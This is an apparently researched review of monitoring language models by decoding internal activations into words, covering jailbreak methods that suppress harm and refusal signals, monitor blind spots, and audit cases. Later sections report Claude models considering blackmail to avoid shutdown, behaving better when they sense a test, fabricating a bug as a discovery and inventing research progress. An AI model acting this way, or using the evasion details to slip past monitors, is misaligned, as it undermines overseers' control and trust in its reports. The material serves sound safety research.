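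With a false-positive rate of 5%, a service that receives a million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, would get about 50,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than a hundred people working eight-hour days. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful and the alarm caught 80% of them, there would be 800 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in sixty would be correct.

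Ordinary traffic contains fewer alarming words than XSTest, so it could trigger far fewer false alarms. Calibrating on difficult prompts also raises the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. A sensible developer would calibrate on a sample of the service's own traffic and keep XSTest as a stress test.

The sample also has to be large. With only 250 prompts, sampling error means the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 8%, or 30,000 to 80,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. To get only 100 false alarms a day, the service would need a rate of 0.01%, and estimating a rate that low would take at least tens of thousands of harmless prompts.

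### What a fixed list misses

Word lists are easy to inspect, so anyone can work out why an alarm went off. But the results may depend on which words are on the list. Prosvirnin and colleagues consider the AUC robust to changes in the list. Mosafer tested this by repeatedly discarding a random half of the safety words, and the AUC moved by as much as 0.37. In the 1.5B Qwen model, where safety training had clearly strengthened the signal, the trained version had a higher AUC than the untrained one in all 200 repetitions. In the smaller models, the order of the two versions often flipped. A list therefore seems fairly safe for detecting large differences, but an alarm threshold depends on the score itself and would need recalibrating after any edit to the list.

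JADR's list is also limited to words that appeared in the readouts of the models under test. A new model's readouts may tend to contain different words.

**Ambiguous words.** A word has one row in the unembedding matrix, whatever its sense. JADR's harm group, for example, includes *payload*, which can be malicious code or the cargo of a rocket. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *bug*, which gets a single score whether the text is about insects or software. The paper splits each token's score into contributions from features that several tokens share. For *bug*, insect features contributed more in one context and software features in the other. In principle, a monitor could track such features instead of words.

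**Concepts that span several tokens.** *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives an example in which a model has to identify a black hole, but the J-lens shows only *black*, at rank 8. Adding *black* to a list would be useless because the word also appears in *black coffee*. Averaging the directions for *black* and *hole* also fails, because "hole black" would have the same average. To measure how much information such shortcuts lose, the researchers split single-token words in two, for example *airport* into *air* and *port*, and tried to recover the original word's direction. Averaging the pieces identified the right word among 500 in only 23–67% of cases, depending on the model.

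Their own method has the model read the whole phrase, derives a direction from the activations that follow, and scores this direction against the activation under study. It identified the split words in at least 98% of cases. On 2,400 prompts with a hidden multi-token concept, it ranked the concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time on average when used with the J-lens. Most failures occurred because the method first has to guess which phrases to score. When the researchers supplied the right phrase, the success rate rose to 80–99%. The higher figure is more relevant to a monitor, whose operator already knows which phrases to watch for, such as "prompt injection". But it measures only sensitivity, so the false-positive rate could still be high.

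**Other languages.** The language of a readout depends partly on the text used to fit the lens. He et al. gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. From the same activation, a J-lens fitted on English text ranked *London* first, while one fitted on Chinese text ranked the Chinese word for London first. Across 80 prompts, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token 51–80% of the time, depending on the layer. On Ministral-3-8B, the range was 64–100%, compared with 1–10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

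An English-only list could therefore miss a concept just because someone built the lens from Chinese text. JADR's three languages provide some protection. The effect on its scores may also be smaller than these percentages suggest, because the percentages cover only the top token and both translations could still be in the top 100.

Some tokens rank highly whatever the model is processing. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) averaged the activations from 100 English sentences and decoded the result with the logit lens. The top tokens were things like articles and punctuation. Subtracting this average from the activation for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was" brought out *delicious* and *cooked*. The subtraction worked only in late layers, where the model's prediction was already strong, and the baseline text had to match the style of the prompt.

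The J-lens has a related problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that it averages over positions where the model is doing very different things, and that some of the Jacobians point to tokens the activation does not represent. Calibration partly corrects for this, because a listed word that ranks highly on every prompt raises harmless and harmful scores alike, and the threshold rises with them. Words that rank highly only in certain kinds of text are harder to handle. *Illegal* may rank highly throughout a legal-advice service, for example, and a threshold calibrated on general traffic would then produce many false alarms.

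### A language-model judge

A developer can ask a second language model whether each decoded token is harmful in context, instead of using a list. In DangerLens, the second model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its input includes the user's prompt, the type of danger and one of the top 20 tokens, but not the token's rank, its layer or the monitored model's answer.

A judge can use the prompt to interpret words that would cause too many false alarms on a fixed list. For a request to help someone cheat on a calculus test, it counted *secret* as a means to a harmful end. A list containing *secret* would also flag prompts about surprise parties and secret recipes. The judge can reject *payload* when the prompt is about rockets.

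Yang and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings. The main human rater agreed with the judge on 107 of 110 explicit hazard words that the judge had given its highest score. This is good evidence that the judge's positive verdicts are reliable, at least for obvious words, but it does not show how many harmful words the judge missed.

Using such a judge as a live alarm has two further problems. The researchers told it in advance which type of danger each prompt involved, and nobody would supply this for real traffic. The judge also reads the prompt, and a capable model could classify the request from that text alone, so a fair test would have to show that adding the decoded tokens improves the classification. Judges are more promising for prompts that look innocent but produce suspicious tokens.

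### Running costs

Monitoring requires first fitting a lens. He et al. needed about 11 hours on one A40, an older data-centre chip, to fit a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B from 100 prompts. They estimate that using 1,000 prompts, as Anthropic did, would take about 110 hours. Yang et al. used about 131 GPU-hours to fit eighteen lenses for models with up to 7 billion parameters, or roughly seven GPU-hours per lens.

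After that, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many words the monitor scores. With a short list, it needs only one inner product per word and layer. On GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, tracking 1,000 words at five layers takes less than 2% of the arithmetic in a forward pass. Even a very short list adds some running time, because every GPU operation takes a moment to launch. Tracking 100 words at five layers accounts for only 0.17% of the arithmetic but added about 1.2% to the running time.

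Scoring the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far more expensive.

| Readout at every generated token, GPT-2 Medium | Extra arithmetic per forward pass |
|---|---|
| 100 words, 5 layers | 0.17% |
| 1,000 words, 5 layers | under 2% |
| Full vocabulary, 1 layer | 17% |
| Full vocabulary, 5 layers | nearly 90% |
| Full vocabulary, all 24 layers | over 400% |

A readout adds proportionally less arithmetic in large models, because their layers require far more of it relative to the size of the vocabulary. For a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a full readout at one layer would add about 1.7% to the model's arithmetic. Reading all 80 layers at every token would still more than double the total.

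JADR uses ranks, so it needs the full vocabulary, but it reads only one position per request. Even on GPT-2 Medium, this takes about as much arithmetic as generating four extra tokens, which is little compared with generating a 300-token reply.

Scoring only the listed words also takes little enough compute to do at every token, but it doesn't give their ranks in the full vocabulary. A softmax over the short list can't replace those ranks, because its probabilities always add up to 1. Even on a question about the weather, some word on a list of violent terms would come first, perhaps with a high probability. The monitor has to use the raw scores instead, with a calibrated threshold for each word.

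A judge takes much more computation than either. On the 4-billion-parameter model, DangerLens takes 72 readouts per prompt, one for each combination of 18 layers and four positions. Each readout gives 20 tokens, which makes 1,440 tokens to judge. Many are repeats, for which the researchers reused the judge's earlier answers. Even so, their checks on 800 prompts, which covered several models and lens settings, involved about 1.8 million relevance labels. At a million requests a day, the same procedure would produce 1.44 billion tokens a day to judge, including repeats.

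## Refusal and danger words inside jailbroken models

An alarm for danger words matters most when a model complies with a harmful request, because an unnoticed refusal does no damage. But much of the evidence comes from plain harmful requests, which safety-trained models usually refuse. Finding *sorry* in the middle layers is unsurprising when the model is about to write it. Fewer studies have looked at successful jailbreaks, and their results are more mixed.

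### Early logit-lens studies

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last prompt token of chat models such as the 32-layer Llama-2-7b-chat. The first few layers decoded to nothing meaningful. From about layer 16 to layer 24, ordinary requests produced words with a positive tone and harmful requests produced words with a negative tone. The later layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave neutral words like "answer" for both kinds of request.

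The researchers also trained small classifiers on the activations. After the first few layers, the classifiers separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with more than 95% accuracy, and did about as well on base models. Base models therefore seem to make this distinction already, and safety training seems to add the link from harmful requests to words of refusal.

Zhou and colleagues then tried three kinds of jailbreak. GCG appends an optimized string of characters to the request, AutoDAN automatically evolves readable prompts, and DeepInception wraps the request in nested fiction. In Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, the middle-layer words became mixed or positive, with tokens such as *Step* and *Sure*. When a jailbreak disturbed these layers only slightly, refusal words became dominant again in later layers and the model refused. In the early layers, the classifiers could still tell jailbreaks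 from both ordinary and plain harmful requests, which the researchers took as a sign that jailbreaks don't prevent those layers from detecting harm.

This last inference is weak. Jailbreaks were a separate category in the classifiers' training data, and a string of gibberish is easy to recognize without any notion of harm. The jailbreaks also succeeded 65% of the time on Vicuna-7B but less than 5% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat, so the Llama activations mostly come from attacks that the model resisted.

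He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, used a stricter test. They trained probes only on matched pairs of plain requests, such as "how to steal personal information" and "how to protect personal information", and then applied the probes to jailbreaks. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. They classified DeepInception prompts as safe in every layer, along with those from ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a task such as filling in a table. By the final layers, they classified AutoDAN prompts as harmful, along with those from PAIR, which uses language models together to rephrase a request repeatedly.

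The decoded words varied in much the same way. For DeepInception and ReNeLLM, the logit lens showed task-related words such as *def* and *Layer*, as well as *Here* and *Sure*, but no refusal words in any layer. For a GCG prompt, *Sure* and *Sorry* were both in the top five, with *Sure* well ahead in the last few layers. For a PAIR prompt, refusal words ranked highly from the middle layers to the end. Checking for a list of refusal words would catch the PAIR prompt and possibly the GCG prompt, but would miss DeepInception and ReNeLLM.

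The PAIR attack could have succeeded despite this result. The readout came from just before the first token of the reply, and a model can start by refusing and then comply.

*JailbreakLens* also shows that a harm signal may not be readable as words. The researchers decoded the directions their probes had learned. Two kinds of probe decoded mostly to sensible words, such as *Sure* at one end and *cannot* and *Sorry* at the other. The third, a linear probe, was slightly more accurate than the others, but its direction decoded mainly to fragments such as *erem* and *lemagne*.

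### HiddenDetect

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used refusal words to build a detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Attackers can exploit the images, for example by putting a harmful request in a picture instead of typing it.

The researchers first listed words that often appeared when models refused harmful prompts. They then decoded the activation at the last prompt token in every layer and added any new refusal-related words from the top five tokens. They repeated this until few new words turned up. The published list has 20 entries, including *sorry*, *illegal*, *dangerous* and *warning*.

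To score a prompt, HiddenDetect decodes the activation at each layer much as the logit lens does, which gives a vector sₖ of token scores. The detector compares it with a vector r that has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 everywhere else. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With 20 listed tokens, r has length √20, so

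Fₖ = cos(sₖ, r) = (sum of the listed words' scores) / (√20 · ‖sₖ‖)

Dividing by the length of sₖ keeps a layer from scoring higher just because all its numbers are large. The score doesn't use ranks, so a listed word adds to the total even if thousands of other words score higher.

To choose the layers, the researchers ran a few safe and unsafe prompts through the model and calculated how much higher F was at each layer, on average, for the unsafe ones. They kept the range between the first and last layers where this gap was larger than in the model's final layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. A prompt's score is the area under the curve of F across that range, and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

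The method is training-free in that it fits no weights, but it needs labelled prompts to choose the layers. Some of the unsafe prompts closely resembled the image attacks in the tests, which may have given the method an advantage on those attacks.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on three models and four sets of prompts. XSTest has 200 unsafe text questions and the 250 harmless ones used to test JADR. FigTxt combines text jailbreaks with 300 ordinary queries. The unsafe prompts in MM-SafetyBench use images of text, generated pictures or both, and those in FigImg use images of text. The harmless examples for both image sets came from MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding. The table gives the AUC for each set, and the last column gives the average for GradSafe, a gradient-based method that was the strongest competitor in the paper's table.

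| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM-chat-v1.1 | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The XSTest results are probably the best guide to how well the score tracks harm itself, because the harmful and harmless examples in the image sets come from different collections and differ in format as well as intent.

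HiddenDetect's performance depended heavily on the choice of layers. In a separate test of LLaVA on FigImg, its AUC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, or chance, with only the remaining ones. JADR, the J-lens scoring protocol, lost little by summing over all layers. The difference may be because HiddenDetect applies the unembedding matrix directly, which works poorly in early layers.

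There is some evidence that the chosen layers also affect refusals. The researchers gave LLaVA harmless queries containing alarming words and counted its refusals. Multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 raised the number of refusals from 33 to 47.

All these AUCs measure how well the detector picks out malicious queries, whether or not the model answered them. The detector could be less sensitive to successful attacks, and the researchers' layer-by-layer curves suggest that it is. Jailbreak versions of a request produced weaker refusal scores than direct versions, and the scores peaked in later layers. Adding generated images delayed the peak further. Attacks succeeded more often the later the scores peaked, so the signal tends to be weak and late in the cases where an alarm would be most useful.

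### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can represent a request as harmful without preparing to refuse it. A monitor that looks for refusal words can therefore miss requests that the model represents as harmful.

Chat software adds template tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activation at the last token of the user's instruction with its activation at the last template token. At each position, they measured where the activations lay for two typical groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which group the exceptions, harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused, were closer to.

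Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to refused harmful requests at the user's last token, but closer to accepted harmless requests at the last template token. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The grouping therefore matched harmfulness at the user's last token, and whether the model would accept or refuse at the last template token.

The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the user's last token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

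Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

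The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. In a LessWrong forum discussion, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making refusal tokens more likely without any deeper decision to decline. The first result is stronger because a direction that only made refusal more likely would not produce "Certainly".

This is a problem for both word-based monitors. JADR's safety group and HiddenDetect's list each mix words for danger with words for refusal, and both monitors read the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track whether the model refuses. A jailbreak that only prevents refusal could keep them from flagging a request, even though the model still represents it as harmful a few tokens earlier. Reading the user's last token as well might help, but a direction fitted to labelled examples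 at that token might not decode to any listed word.

The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether the activation at the earlier position is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. It detected 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion against the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

### What successful jailbreaks suppress

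Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally produced a low refusal signal, though for some the harmfulness signal still remained high. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that similarity to the refusal direction drops markedly when models process jailbreaks.

An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that the harmfulness signal can fall too. In most of the models tested, successful jailbreaks had significantly weaker harmfulness representations at the end of the instruction. The effect was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. However, the jailbreaks that reduced the signal most, such as those using poems, were not the ones that succeeded most often, so weakening the signal is evidently not the only way for a jailbreak to work.

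The conflict may come from the choice of attacks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreaks. The table shows their results for layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are well separated.

| Jailbreak | Approach | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
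| DAN | Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Rephrases the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The PAIR row is consistent with the refusal words in *JailbreakLens* and shows that a refusal signal in the prompt does not guarantee a refusal. In CodeAttack, the activations before the reply were close to those for harmless prompts. The table is based on fitted directions, so it doesn't show which words a lens would produce. But if the words follow the directions, a monitor that reads only the end of the prompt has little to detect in CodeAttack, even with a good word list.

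Chua and colleagues built a defence on these findings by fine-tuning models so that harmful inputs would activate both directions together, before and during the reply. On average across four kinds of jailbreak, this cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

### JADR's comparison of six models

The harmful prompts in JADR are plainly forbidden requests, so it does not test jailbreaks, although the *Silent Alarm* paper discusses them. Besides scoring the readouts, Prosvirnin and colleagues had each model answer these requests and used an automatic grader to rate the answers from 0 to 1 for harm. In the table, an answer counts as harmful if it scored 0.5 or higher.

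| Model | AUC of the safety score | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-SafeRL-4B (extra safety training) | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0% |

One version of Qwen3-4B had the refusal direction removed from its weights to stop it refusing. It gave harmful answers to 90.4% of the requests, and the alarm was barely better than chance. Across all 35 layers, the original model's readouts contained an average of 442 safety words for a harmful request and 72 for a harmless one. In the edited model, the averages were 18.5 and 19.1.

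Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that safety in this model is broken at the level of representation. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation. JADR reads the position where activations track whether the model refuses. The edit removed the direction that produces refusals, so it probably also removed many refusal words from the readout. The model may still represent the requests as harmful at the user's last token, which JADR doesn't read.

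Even at the position JADR reads, words for compliance, such as *guide* and *step*, separated the two sets of requests with an AUC of 0.838. This doesn't necessarily mean the model recognized danger, since the forbidden requests may ask for instructions more often. Either way, a monitor that looks only for safety words would be almost useless on this model.

**The smallest model.** Qwen3-1.7B looks like a model that recognizes danger and often complies anyway. But the AUC is an average over all the harmful requests, and it can conceal a complete failure on some of them. Suppose the safety score ranked perfectly on the 79.6% of requests that did not get a harmful answer, and did no better than chance on the other 20.4%. The AUC would be

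0.796 × 1 + 0.204 × 0.5 = 0.898

which is almost exactly the measured 0.895. The alarm could therefore be useless on precisely the requests that the model answers. It could also be equally good on both groups. To find out, one would have to calculate the AUC separately for the requests with harmful answers.

This explanation can't account for Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, the model with extra safety training. Even if all the other requests were ranked perfectly, those with harmful answers would need an average AUC of at least 0.93 to bring the total to 0.976. If the grades are right, the readout shows safety words for most of the requests that the model went on to answer harmfully. This would be good evidence that a word readout can warn of a harmful answer.

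However, the researchers doubt the grades. Training rewarded the model for safety and helpfulness and penalized unnecessary refusals, so the model was meant to offer a safe alternative instead of refusing outright. Its answers to dangerous requests begin with something like "It is important to clarify that your request is illegal" and then make a suggestion. They contain none of the standard refusal phrases the search looked for, which explains the 0%. The grader gives its lowest scores to plain refusals and may have scored long, safe answers as harmful. Yet the paper's conclusion cites this model as one that recognizes danger and still discloses harmful information. The figures can't support that claim unless someone checks the answers.

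The standard opening could also explain the high AUC, because a model that is about to write that a request is illegal is likely to have *illegal* in its readout, whether the rest of the answer is safe or harmful.

### Signals during the answer

Even when a jailbreak hides the harm in a prompt, the model still has to process the harmful answer as it writes it. Chua and colleagues found that both signals returned strongly during replies to DAN and PAIR, and partly during replies to CodeAttack. They conclude that the models detect the harm in what they are writing, but too late to change the course of the reply. An external monitor could still use the signals to cut the reply off.

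This result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers derived the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing activations from harmful and harmless answers, so it may partly respond to the subject of the text. They also measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, and a live monitor would not have that position in advance.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found a better place to read activations. They took replies from public collections of harmless and harmful conversations and compared activations at different points. At the last generated token, harmless and harmful replies were hard to tell apart, and this became harder as the reply went on. This is consistent with Mosafer's weak results from averaging a word score over the reply.

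The researchers then inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into a temporary copy of the conversation, so the reply the user received was unaffected. Linear probes on the activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. A plausible reason is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of their turn, so the model does much of its checking when it reads these tokens.

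In the main test, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a harmful answer and let it continue. They compared the probe with a second method, in which the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted template and the monitor checks them for a refusal. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of harmful text, across four sets of requests.

| Method | Harmful answers stopped |
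|---|---|
| Model alone | 0–1.3% |
| Look for a refusal after the inserted tokens | 79–94% |
| Probe on the inserted tokens | 99.7–100% |
| Granite Guardian, a separate model that reads the text | 96–99.6% |

The probe also raised few false alarms, flagging 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But by this point the harm is visible in the text, and Granite Guardian did nearly as well without access to activations. The probe's clearer advantage is speed. It reuses the model's stored computations, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate text classifier needed nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

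The harmful text in this test came from another model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, so the test doesn't show what happens when a jailbreak gets a model to write such an answer itself. They tested that separately with four kinds of jailbreak, checking every 25 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from over 50% to 2%.

The comparison between the probe and the search for a refusal is the most relevant one for a word readout. On Gemma, the inserted tokens usually led to an actual refusal, so a lens applied there would probably show refusal words too. On a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the search for refusals worked less well, while the probe still stopped nearly everything. The activations contained enough information to identify the harm, but the model did not reliably turn it into refusal words.

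## Unspoken deception and test awareness found in audits

In a jailbreak, the harmful aim comes from the user and is somewhere in the prompt, even if disguised. A monitor may also have to detect aims and suspicions that come from the model itself. Before releasing a model, developers look for these in alignment audits, which examine how it behaves in staged situations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's audits of Claude and to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

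### The blackmail scenario

In one scenario, Claude is a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will shut Claude down later that day. The scenario tests whether Claude will use the affair to stop the shutdown. The researchers decoded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at selected points in the prompt, before it began its reply.

| What Sonnet 4.5 was reading | Words in the readouts |
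|---|---|
| An early part of the prompt | fake, fictional |
| The emails about the affair | leverage, black (the start of "blackmail"), compromise, scandal |
| The end of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| The announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| A timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | destruction, death, shutdown |
| The last position before its reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

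The J-lens paper interprets this sequence as Claude identifying a chance for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considering coercion. But many of these words would also appear in a good summary of the emails, so they could show only that Claude understood the plot, not that it was considering taking part. *Assassination* and *murder* fit this explanation less well, since the emails are about an affair and a shutdown.

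Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs, so an alarm for words like *leverage* would have gone off before replies that contained no blackmail.

### Removing the words for a test

The early words *fake* and *fictional* suggest that Claude may have behaved well because it recognized a test. The readouts alone can't confirm this, because a word can be readable without affecting behaviour. The researchers therefore tried ablation, which means removing something from the model's activations and checking what changes.

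They looked through the top 20 tokens at each layer and position for six versions of the scenario and picked out about thirty that clearly referred to artificiality, such as *fake*, *scenario*, *simulation* and *mock*. They then ran each version 30 times with those tokens' J-lens directions removed from the activations at every position in every layer with readable content.

Claude stated in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of the ordinary runs. With the directions removed, this fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180 (7%). If removing the directions had no effect, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the runs without them would be about one in 10,000.

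In most of the ablated runs, Claude still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognizing a test, though it seems to have depended partly on it.

Neel Nanda offers a more mundane explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. J-lens directions make a model more likely to say particular words, so removing them may have stopped Claude from writing that the scenario was fake. Leaving out that sentence can change the conclusion Claude's reasoning reaches. The ablation would then have changed Claude's behavior by changing what it wrote rather than by removing an unspoken belief.

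Nanda still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail even in the roughly 52 ordinary runs where it did not mention a test. If only the missing sentence mattered, around 7% of those runs, or about four, should have included an attempt, though 52 runs is a small sample.

Another experiment in the J-lens paper used a sparse autoencoder, a network separate from the J-lens that breaks activations down into many learned features. One feature had the J-lens readout *fake*, *fraud* and *suspicious*, although it was most active on technical and scientific prose and a researcher might have labelled it "technical exposition" on that basis. It was also active on the blackmail prompt. When the researchers suppressed it, the number of runs in which Claude called the scenario a test fell from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50, which supports the J-lens readout.

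Both experiments concern only the words for a test. They provide no evidence about whether *leverage* or *survival* affected anything Claude did.

### How often Claude recognizes a test

If Claude behaves better when it recognizes a test, safety test results may be too optimistic, so it matters how often it recognizes one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. In one blackmail transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

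To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one description did.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter article about the same work, reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test. In real conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1%. Ten of sixteen evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested.

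These figures could be inflated because a transcript counts as test-aware if the judge flags the description of any one of fifty tokens. If the judge wrongly flagged only one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware through error alone. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that in ordinary text, but the subject of a conversation can also trigger a false positive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that two of 50 internal coding sessions counted as test-aware, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

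The benchmark figure also needs careful interpretation because some descriptions identified the SWE-bench format by name. Recognizing a familiar set of problems is different from suspecting that one's behavior is being checked, and only the suspicion gives a model a reason to behave better than usual. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, is a copy of Claude and might also recognize the format on its own.

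Two checks suggest that the measure tracks something real. The researchers computed a direction by comparing activations on prompts that announced a test with activations on matched prompts that didn't. Adding this direction to Claude's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and the measured rate fell or stayed the same on every one. These experiments show that the measurement responds when test awareness changes, but unlike the blackmail ablation, they don't test whether test awareness changes what Claude does.

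The measure can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail evaluation, it found test awareness less often than Claude openly stated it. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

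The J-lens paper tried a measure that takes much less compute. Its score is the average log-probability that the lens assigns to *fictional* and *simulation*, minus the average for a hundred unrelated words such as *recipe* and *guitar*. At the start of Opus 4.6's turns, the score distinguished positions the autoencoder had flagged from unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. It also changed as expected when the researchers added or subtracted a test-awareness direction, and fell on average when they made prompts more realistic.

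However, only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. One reason may be that *fictional* can rank highly for other reasons. In a separate experiment, it often did so when Claude was playing a character. The researchers suggest using more words and having a language model filter out cases like a conversation about novels.

### Cases picked by hand

The other audit scenarios have no ablation, so they show only that certain words appeared alongside certain behaviour.

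In the most striking case, which involved a prompt injection, an auditing program invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose research on interpreting AI models. The program returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these claims and instead reported research progress that it had made up.

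No reason for this behaviour appears in the transcript, but at a position inside the fabricated results, the J-lens readout included *fake*, *injection*, *prompt*, *fraud* and *poison*. When the user then asked whether Opus 4.5 had seen the results, the readout at the question mark included *transparency*, *honest* and *disclosure*. The natural interpretation is that Opus 4.5 left out the results because it took them for an attack. Nanda had not thought of this explanation when first reading the transcript and was very impressed. A researcher could test the explanation by removing the directions for *fake* and *injection* and checking whether the model then discusses the results.

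In another case, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. It failed, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. According to the J-lens paper, *panic* appeared at the comma where the model switched plans. *Fake* appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception, and persisted while the model went back and forth between the fabrication and another honest attempt.

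The paper counts *panic* as an emotional reaction, but the word may have come from the subject of the task, since "kernel panic" is the standard name for a type of system crash. *Fake* is better evidence because it matches what the model went on to do. Decoding it gave only a small practical advantage, since a monitor that read the model's reasoning and code edits would also have had a good chance of catching the fabrication.

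A third case shows how a word associated with deception can appear for an innocent reason. A tool gave Opus 4.6 a wrong value, and the model silently replaced it with the right one. *Hiding* had appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private, rather than to a plan to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the same behaviour with a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Their autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model reported its answer. They concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They also traced the computation with a separate method, which indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

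The researchers picked these transcripts by hand and already knew what the model had done when they interpreted the readouts. Reading ten tokens at each of 50 layers for every position in a 1,000-token transcript gives half a million entries, and anyone who searches that many for suspicious words is likely to find some. These examples also can't show how often *fake* or *hiding* appears in honest sessions, which a developer would need to know before using either word to trigger an alarm.

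### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

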